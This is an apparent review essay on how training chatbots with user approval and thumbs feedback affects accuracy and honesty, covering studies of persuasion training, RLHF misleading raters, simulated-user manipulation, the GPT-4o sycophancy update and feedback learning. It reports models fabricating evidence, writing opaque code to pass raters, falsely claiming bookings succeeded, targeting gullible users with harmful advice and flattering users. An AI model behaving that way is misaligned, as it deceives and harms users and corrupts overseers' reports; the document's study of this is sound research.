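There is good evidence that people accept wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer hard two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. A model that was always wrong persuaded them in 48% of cases, and one that was always right persuaded them in 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

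When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, those figures changed to 21% and 67%. The first premise may therefore not hold when users see the outcome before they give feedback. The 48% would probably also be lower for easier questions, since the researchers chose questions that students got right only about half the time.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training rewards persuasion directly. They had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the prosecutor raised a juror model's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training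 steps. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Logical arguments also persuaded the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from made-up claims. The juror was itself a language model. A prosecutor also argues for one side, whereas most people who consult a chatbot want the right answer. The experiment therefore shows how readily training can teach a model to make up persuasive claims, but not how often ordinary chatbot training would do so.

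The models could mislead without intending to. As training went on, they became worse at identifying which details they had made up and the evidence didn't contain, even when Wei and colleagues asked them directly. A chatbot could likewise become more misleading while getting worse at identifying which of its claims are true.

The third premise, that the model can write such answers, is weakest for a model that knows its subject. If only 0.1% of the answers in the worked example were wrong but reassuring, instead of 10%, one of them would be selected as the best of 16 only 1.6% of the time. But if the company then trained the chatbot to imitate the selected answers exactly and repeated the process, the share would reach about 23% after the second round and 98% after the third. Real training is less exact, but the example shows how a rare fault can spread if nobody checks the answers between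 rounds.

### An experiment with paid raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the whole argument with human raters on two tasks. In the reading comprehension task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests during that time.

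For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots. In the programming task, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

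| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved (*b*), before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They don't seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The figures for *b* cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

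Before training, the reading model often defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which exposed its errors. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer. It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice, and made up evidence more convincingly. In one case, a rater accepted a wrong answer about the funding of academic journals because of what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics.

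The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters found it hard to follow and relied on a few tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem looked worse because it failed the rater's first test, even though it passed 58% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience as raters, after dismissing candidates who did badly in a practice phase. On the reading task, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Chatbot users get no bonus for finding a mistake and usually aren't looking for one, so they may be easier to satisfy.

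Unlike the raters, users can take as long as they like. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so the raters could only skim it. More time would probably have exposed many of the errors, since the dataset's correct answers came from people with no time limit. But most users don't spend a quarter of an hour checking an answer before they click, and more time would have helped the warfarin user only if they had spent it looking up the drugs.

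### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later tried to reproduce the reading result and found serious problems with it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that for roughly 87% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When they re-ran the training, the model learned to choose the same option for almost every question.

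The reward model scored the argument without the passage, using only the question and the two options, so its score could reflect only how good the argument sounded. The model in training therefore had little chance of being right, was not penalised for errors, and could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Meta's Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy remained close to chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

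According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limits on information were deliberate, because human evaluators often have incomplete information too. But the original paper doesn't mention these limits and presents the training as standard practice. The new result is strong evidence against the idea that training on approval generally leaves accuracy unchanged.

Chandna and colleagues' re-run gives less evidence about whether the remaining errors become more convincing, because they didn't repeat the part with human raters. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how many of those answers people would have approved. They re-ran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. In programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't repeat the training.

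Of the two faults, the reward model's lack of access to the facts matters more for specialised fields. It makes the reward model much like one trained on lay users' clicks, since the warfarin user didn't know about the interaction either. The other fault, that the model being trained also lacks the facts, is less realistic, because a current chatbot's training data probably includes many texts about warfarin and ibuprofen. Chandna and colleagues corrected and restored the two faults together, so they didn't test a model that has the facts with a reward model that lacks them, which is the combination closest to a strong chatbot with lay users.

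Other work has found that training on ratings can make language more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after such training, more than 80% of an assistant's answers received a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). A reader who checks each sentence separately could miss paltering.

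### Training on simulated thumbs

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped lead an experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. A language model played each user and scored the chatbot's answers from that user's point of view. In each round, the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations got a thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth got a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on those labels with KTO, the method for unpaired feedback, and used the updated version in the next round.

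Williams and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and tested it in four environments:

| Environment | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user feels drawn to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
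| Advice: the user is unsure about doing something risky | A good experience after doing it | To play down the risks |
| Politics: the user's question hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained chatbot suggested taking a break and said that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful. Any damage to the organ would appear later, so a thumbs-up at that point would reflect only how the patient felt.

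The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot could discover it only through random variation in its own answers. It also appeared in a further test of the therapy environment, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. In this test, the chatbot could read notes about each user's history and character, and the notes on those 2% described traits such as gullibility. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful advice while still treating the others properly. A company that read 100 random conversations would expect to see only about two with susceptible users.

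Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often failed to detect the harmful behaviour, so the better scores could have given false reassurance.

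The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some environments. In the booking environment, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by warning a film fan that subtitles can be tiring. The filter often missed this subtler tactic. In the therapy and politics environments, it caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

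The most obvious objection is that the researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does with such feedback but not how common the feedback is. Williams and colleagues answer that it only has to come from a small minority of users. That is reasonable, but the susceptible 2% had notes that made them easy to identify, and the chatbot sometimes had slightly more trouble telling users apart in follow-up tests with subtler cues. Real users would also eventually discover that a restaurant had no table for them, although any thumbs-up they gave before the visit would already be in the data. In the published test on real users, Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" too often, which is a much milder fault.

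Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is riskier than ratings from paid reviewers in one respect, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about a user, including what that user has said in earlier conversations. It usually has no information about the reviewer who will score its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on reviewers in general.

### Rewards for correctness

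The fourth premise is only partly true of commercial chatbots, because companies also reward them for being correct. Wen and colleagues tested this by repeating their training with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy improved, and *b* rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. Human approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward didn't encourage good ones, and raters tended to say they were unsure. A company that compared the two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have missed the improvement in accuracy.

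A reliable correctness check can outweigh approval even if it counts for less than half of the score, as the earlier mixed-reward example showed. But a company can check some questions much more easily than others. Suppose the check covers 80% of questions in the best-of-*n* example, and the chatbot picks the best of 16 answers to each. Accuracy rises from 70% to almost 100% on the checked questions but falls to 19% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises to 84%, so the chatbot looks much better even though people who ask the unchecked questions get much worse advice. In real training, good habits from the checked questions might carry over to the unchecked ones, which can't happen with best-of-*n* selection. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits often carried over between environments, but they didn't test whether accuracy does.

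Wei and colleagues got their best results when they combined guidance to the prosecutor on acceptable strategies, training on a small number of honest examples and a penalty for misleading arguments. Training it to detect fabrications didn't reliably help without the other measures. The penalty depended on a judge that could compare each claim with the list of evidence for the trial. To penalise misleading advice about warfarin, the judge would have to know which drugs interact with it.

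## When users prefer answers that agree with them

The person who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen approved a wrong answer because they couldn't tell what was wrong with it. Another patient might approve the same answer because they hoped for it. This patient might write that they have taken the two drugs together for years without trouble, so the combination must be safe, and the chatbot might agree. Such agreement is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

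Users may approve a wrong answer because they cannot spot the error or because the answer agrees with them. These failures overlap but need different remedies. Raters who know more would catch a plausible error, and most users would withdraw their approval once a pharmacist had explained it. But a patient who has defended a habit for years may argue with the pharmacist too. Expertise does not reliably prevent this bias, since a lawyer who asks whether their own argument is sound would also like to hear yes. For sycophancy, it helps to have someone other than the asker judge the answer.

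An example with invented numbers shows how users' preference for agreement can affect thumbs data. Suppose users ask yes-or-no questions and mention the answer they expect, which is right 70% of the time. They approve 90% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that don't. A chatbot that is always correct would get 81% approval, while one that always agrees would get 90% approval but be right only 70% of the time. In an A/B test with equal traffic to both, users would approve about 85% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, because every wrong answer would go to someone who already believed it.

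If users were right 95% of the time, the correct chatbot would get 88.5% approval, 1.5 percentage points less than the agreeable one. Agreeing therefore gains the most extra approval where users are most often mistaken, which probably includes many questions in specialised fields.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

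The update combined the additional reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs with other changes, including new ways of using fresher data and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

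Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one is unchanged. If a primary reward makes up 90% of the total score and a new signal then takes a fifth of the total, the primary reward's share falls to 72%. OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Neither of its accounts describes a version trained with the other changes but without the thumbs reward, which would show how much the thumbs data mattered. Thumbs data was a likely contributor, but OpenAI did not name it as the sole cause.

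The warning signs before the launch were faint. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who are experienced model designers, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet nobody had told the testers to look for it, and no pre-launch test tracked it. OpenAI launched the model because of the favourable test results and user feedback, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

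The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs clicks, which the training had just rewarded. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved. Users' enjoyment of agreement probably affects the test's other measures too.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So user feedback helped expose the fault, and probably helped cause it too. OpenAI didn't specify what kind of feedback this was, but with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a weekend of complaints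 could easily reveal something a small test had missed.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to treat problems such as made-up facts, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

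That August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment. It didn't explain what had changed or whether thumbs clicks still served as a reward. It also said it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are an imperfect safeguard against sycophancy, since people may return to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

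Later models are much less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company's safety report on the successor to GPT-4o, reports significant advances in reducing sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

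Transluce, an outside nonprofit laboratory, also found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o.

Better human judgement may explain some of the progress. Báo Gia Lai reports that OpenAI's paid reviewers work under guidelines that discourage excessive flattery. For an update described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. But OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether sycophancy fell because the company gave thumbs data less weight, because it penalised flattery directly, or for some other reason.

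### What Claude's users approved

Anthropic has studied which responses its users give a thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values, for example by sending a personal message the chatbot wrote.

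In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 posed a severe risk to users' beliefs, the most common type of severe risk. When beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, the chatbot endorsed dangerous claims about vaccines, HIV and home-made medical treatments, and dropped its caution after users pushed back.

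Rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so it can't be explained just by people rating chats about relationships, say, more generously than chats about code.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but substantially below average when they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's script or moral verdict. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the regret these users often expressed, in remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." This suggests that ratings collected after people have seen the consequences could be more informative. However, a false belief may never produce regret, because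 the person who holds it thinks it is true.

These last two results are less surprising because the signs of actual harm partly predict the ratings. Someone who tells the chatbot "you've opened my eyes" is likely to click thumbs-up, and someone who blames it for a ruined relationship is likely to click thumbs-down. The broader finding about risky conversations is less vulnerable to this problem, though the classifier could still have treated a user's enthusiasm as a sign of risk.

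Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so users may have given a thumbs-up for something harmless in it. They saw no alternative replies, so the data can't show that they would have rated a more careful answer lower. People who choose to rate conversations are also not typical of all users. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users noticed this behaviour and disliked it, the ratings should have shown it.

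Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model trained on preferences, had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts intended to draw out harmful answers, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and another Claude model judged which answers were harmful by the study's definition. They then used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, for best-of-*n* selection.

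Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of harmful answers. This is better than one might expect from the thumbs data, since a model that predicted raw clicks might have favoured such answers. But this preference model would also do little to discourage a chatbot that already gave them. The prompts were artificial, and the judging model sometimes labelled answers inconsistently for no apparent reason, which could have hidden a weak preference for or against harmful answers.

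### Whether resisting the user costs approval

Experiments are useful here because the Claude data can't separate agreement from everything else in a conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test.

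When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%. The model had the same knowledge each time, but some instructions made it give in to the user.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Perhaps there was little more approval to gain, because the ordinary version already matched users' stated views on 72% to 80%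 of test questions, when a neutral model would match half. If so, training on approval would penalise a chatbot for putting accuracy first more than it would reward extreme sycophancy.

The policy questions in this study had no agreed right answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other tasks, so the study doesn't show people choosing wrong answers over right ones. Their instructions also changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. If people disliked a cold tone, a company could make the accurate version warmer without losing anything, but a change of tone wouldn't fully solve the problem if they disliked disagreement itself. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so the lower approval can't be dismissed as a trade-off for better writing.

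People can also resist criticism of their own work. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), users of an AI system that reviews scientific papers rated its comments on weaknesses as the least accurate part of the reviews, and found more critical reviews less helpful. Some of the criticisms may have been wrong, and a paper's authors are well placed to know. But authors also have a stake in the verdict, so their thumbs-down isn't a reliable sign of an error.

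### Emotional support

A chatbot that comforts a user can easily end up agreeing with them. Suppose a user writes that a friend who hasn't replied for two days must despise them. The chatbot could soothe them by saying that the silence must hurt, reframe the situation by suggesting that the friend is busy, or endorse their view by agreeing that the friend is cruel. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied these three behaviours separately in *What Users Cannot See*.

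The researchers collected 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the answers for each behaviour. Then 94 adults, who weren't required to have clinical training, rated a smaller set of 90 answers. Each person read one post and rated its three answers from 0 to 4, without knowing which instructions had produced which answer.

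| | No instructions | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing, compared with no instructions (standard deviations) | – | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | – | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | – | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Lay rating of helpfulness | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| Lay rating of desirability | 2.77 | 2.93 | 2.67 |

The friend endorsed users' views more than the therapist did, but lay raters found them about equally helpful. The small differences in desirability weren't statistically significant. These ratings alone are weak evidence that people are indifferent to endorsement. The friend and therapist differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so even raters who disliked endorsement might have given them similar average ratings.

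A better test is whether people notice endorsement when asked to look for it. Chi and colleagues had the lay raters mark specific behaviours in each answer, and two raters from a university counselling programme did the same for 60 of the answers. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. For 18 of these, most of the lay raters also marked endorsement (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). They caught 86% of the agreed instances of soothing and 67% of those of reframing. They seldom raised false alarms about endorsement, leaving it unmarked 86% of the time when both trained raters had found none.

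The lay raters were reading about a stranger's troubles, so they had little personal reason to want the chatbot to agree. They seem to have overlooked the endorsement, much as patients overlook a plausible error, because agreement in a warm reply can be mistaken for kindness. The person who wrote the post would find it just as hard to notice and might also want the chatbot to agree.

Training in counselling helped, but the two trained raters still agreed less about endorsement than about soothing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing. The 30 instances they agreed on were probably the more obvious ones, so lay raters might miss a larger share of the subtle ones. Endorsement isn't always a fault, because a user who calls a friend cruel may be right. Chi and colleagues examined only the chatbot's first reply and didn't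 measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off.

### A writing assistant that asked for more effort

Users can also give a tool lower ratings because it makes them do more of the work, even when the result is better. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a client. For the first brief, about half the participants used a version that asked them to plan before it wrote anything, by specifying their reader, message and desired outcome and then choosing an approach and structure. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary version.

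A language model graded all 594 briefs on a scale from 1 to 4, after the researchers removed formatting that might affect the grades. The planning group's first briefs scored 0.09 points higher, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters read 107 of the briefs with formatting intact and found a larger advantage of 0.44 points. Yet the planning group rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported a higher mental load, 4.71 out of 10 against 3.96.

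The planning version would probably have lost an A/B test based on thumbs-ups. Kewenig and colleagues attribute its lower ratings to the effort it required. Wounded pride is an unlikely explanation, because the assistant hadn't contradicted anyone.

The ratings may have been reasonable. The planning group spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and a busy person could decide that the improvement wasn't worth the extra time. But participants rated helpfulness before part of the benefit had appeared. On the second brief, without the planning questions, the same group wrote clearer instructions to the AI and again scored higher, by 0.07 points, while taking about as long as everyone else.

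Clicks on individual suggestions can also fail to show whether the AI helped the user. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) examined AI help for people writing about what they were grateful for. Those who clicked "like" on more of the AI's writing prompts also rated the experience more highly, but the clicks were not significantly related to their well-being, which the exercise was supposed to improve.

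## Whether learning from ratings and reactions makes models more accurate

Training a chatbot on user feedback could make it more accurate, because some of that feedback depends on whether the answer was right. Researchers can test this by training a model on the feedback and checking its answers, but most published experiments lack something this test requires.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test measures correctness without relying on users, for example by having experts grade the answers or by comparing them with reference answers. If researchers instead measured approval, or scored answers with a reward model trained on approval, a chatbot that had only learned to please users would seem to have become more accurate.

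The test must also include a second model that gets the same training without the users' ratings, because a chatbot that trains on its own logs may improve just from thousands of examples of what people ask. One way to build the comparison is to shuffle the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs among answers to similar questions. Both models then train on the same questions, answers and number of thumbs-ups, but in the shuffled data a thumbs-up carries no information about the answer it is attached to.

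Suppose a pharmacy chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly before training, 76% after training on real clicks, and 75% after training on shuffled clicks. Practice with pharmacy questions accounts for five percentage points of the improvement, and the real clicks account for one. Without the shuffled clicks as a comparison, the company would credit the real clicks with all six points.

Meta's experiment with Love Reactions came close to this comparison, since one version of the chatbot gave hearts no weight, but the experiment didn't measure accuracy.

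### Star ratings on eBay

An early study of machine translation met both requirements. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. They left about 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

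The researchers used these ratings to train a translation model that had not previously been trained on product titles. They measured its accuracy with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Training on eBay's data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Real star ratings as the reward | 28.2 |
| Randomised star ratings as the reward | 28.2 |
| Imitating only the five-star translations | 34.4 |
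| Imitating a random sample of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the translations | 34.5 |

Shoppers' real ratings of eBay's translations were no more useful as a reward than random ratings. Training the model to imitate the five-star translations raised its score by six points, but imitating a random sample of the translations worked about as well, so the improvement came from the translations themselves rather than from shoppers' ratings.

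Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or their purchase as a whole. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles, their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, a title for bean seeds averaged one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. However, the annotators barely agreed with each other either (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the titles were strings of keywords, which are hard to grade.

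The researchers had more success with implicit feedback. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers treated the search as a clue to the right words. A shopper who types "candado" and clicks on a bicycle lock probably wants to see "candado" in the title instead of "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Rewarding the model for using shoppers' words raised its score for matching their searches from 63 to 68, and BLEU from 34.4 to 34.5. This was better than the result from star ratings, but again nearly all of the gain in BLEU came from seeing eBay's translations. Unlike a star rating, a search also shows which word the shopper would use.

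### Thumbs clicks on BlenderBot 3

Meta tried thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it put on a public website in August 2022. Adults in the United States could chat with it and rate any message.

The company expected some users to give bad feedback on purpose. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that accompanied the launch, describes a test of ways to filter them out. When half the users in the test data were trolls, ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. The best filter reduced it to 12%, and did little harm when there were no trolls. It trained a model on part of the data, predicted the remaining labels, and removed users and examples that disagreed with the predictions too often. This is a sensible way to catch trolls, but it could also remove a pharmacist who keeps rejecting answers that most patients approve.

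In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the clicks from roughly the first three months. Paid crowdworkers judged samples of the messages, with three people voting on each. They approved 90% of the messages that users had liked, 83% of those without a click, and about half of those that users had disliked. Both kinds of click were therefore informative, a thumbs-down more so than a thumbs-up. But the crowdworkers were mainly judging whether a message was appropriate, relevant and coherent, which most people can do without special training.

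Xu and colleagues then trained reward models to predict such judgements, and tested them on messages where all three crowdworkers agreed. A reward model trained on 94,428 clicks was right 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after the researchers filtered out unreliable users. One trained on 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered clicks raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison favoured the crowdworker judgements, because the test labels came from the same kind of worker.

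The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 in several ways. They measured the share of its answers that their best reward model classified as good, and how much the wording overlapped with answers from lab members.

| Training | Rated good by the reward model | Overlap with the lab's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Imitating all the chatbot's logged messages, without verdicts | 84.2% | 16.6 |
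| Learning directly from users' clicks | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Learning from a reward model trained only on clicks | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Learning from the best reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |

Xu and colleagues found no significant gain from learning directly from the clicks. Training a reward model on the clicks and using it to label every message scored much better in the first column. But the reward model that produced those scores was itself trained partly on the same clicks, so the scores aren't an independent measure. Overlap with the lab's answers is a more independent measure, and there the gain over imitation without verdicts was only about 0.2 points. Overlap is also a crude measure of quality, because a correct answer in different words scores badly.

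Evaluators judged 94.4% of responses from the finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. Its training also used the crowdworkers' judgements and several safety datasets, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the clicks.

### Small models that learn from their users every night

These studies retrained a model once or a few times. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) examined what happens when a model learns from its users every night. The experiments used language models small enough to run on a phone, with 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were worth learning from, and the model trained overnight on those attempts and recent examples from earlier days. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, lasting from two weeks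 to a year, and regularly tested the models on tasks they hadn't practised.

Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The software gives each purchase a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits. The simulated shoppers knew whether they had got what they asked for. In the first experiment, all the models began at about 13, and after two weeks their average scores depended heavily on the judge:

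| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the user | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The stated verdict is the closest of these to a thumbs click. These users called a purchase perfect only when it was entirely right, and sometimes said nothing, so each run had at most seven lessons in two weeks, none of them a failed attempt. Three of the five runs scored between 54 and 61, almost as high as with the true outcome, while the other two barely improved.

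Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. Kongsilp followed five of these runs for a whole year, and in each the model also received feedback from the user. The average score of the five peaked at 52 after about six days and ended at 5, while a run that used the true outcome ended at 61.

Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a small language model that reads the user's request and reaction but never sees the attempt. An early version worked fairly well when users reacted plainly. With a later version and users who behaved more like real people, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In one case, a user asked for men's loafers and the model didn't buy any. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave that reaction full marks, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it were a success.

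The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In recorded reactions where users politely complained or gave up, it mistook the reaction for approval only 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the average of 63 for runs that used true outcomes. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single reaction on the first night, in which the user politely gave up.

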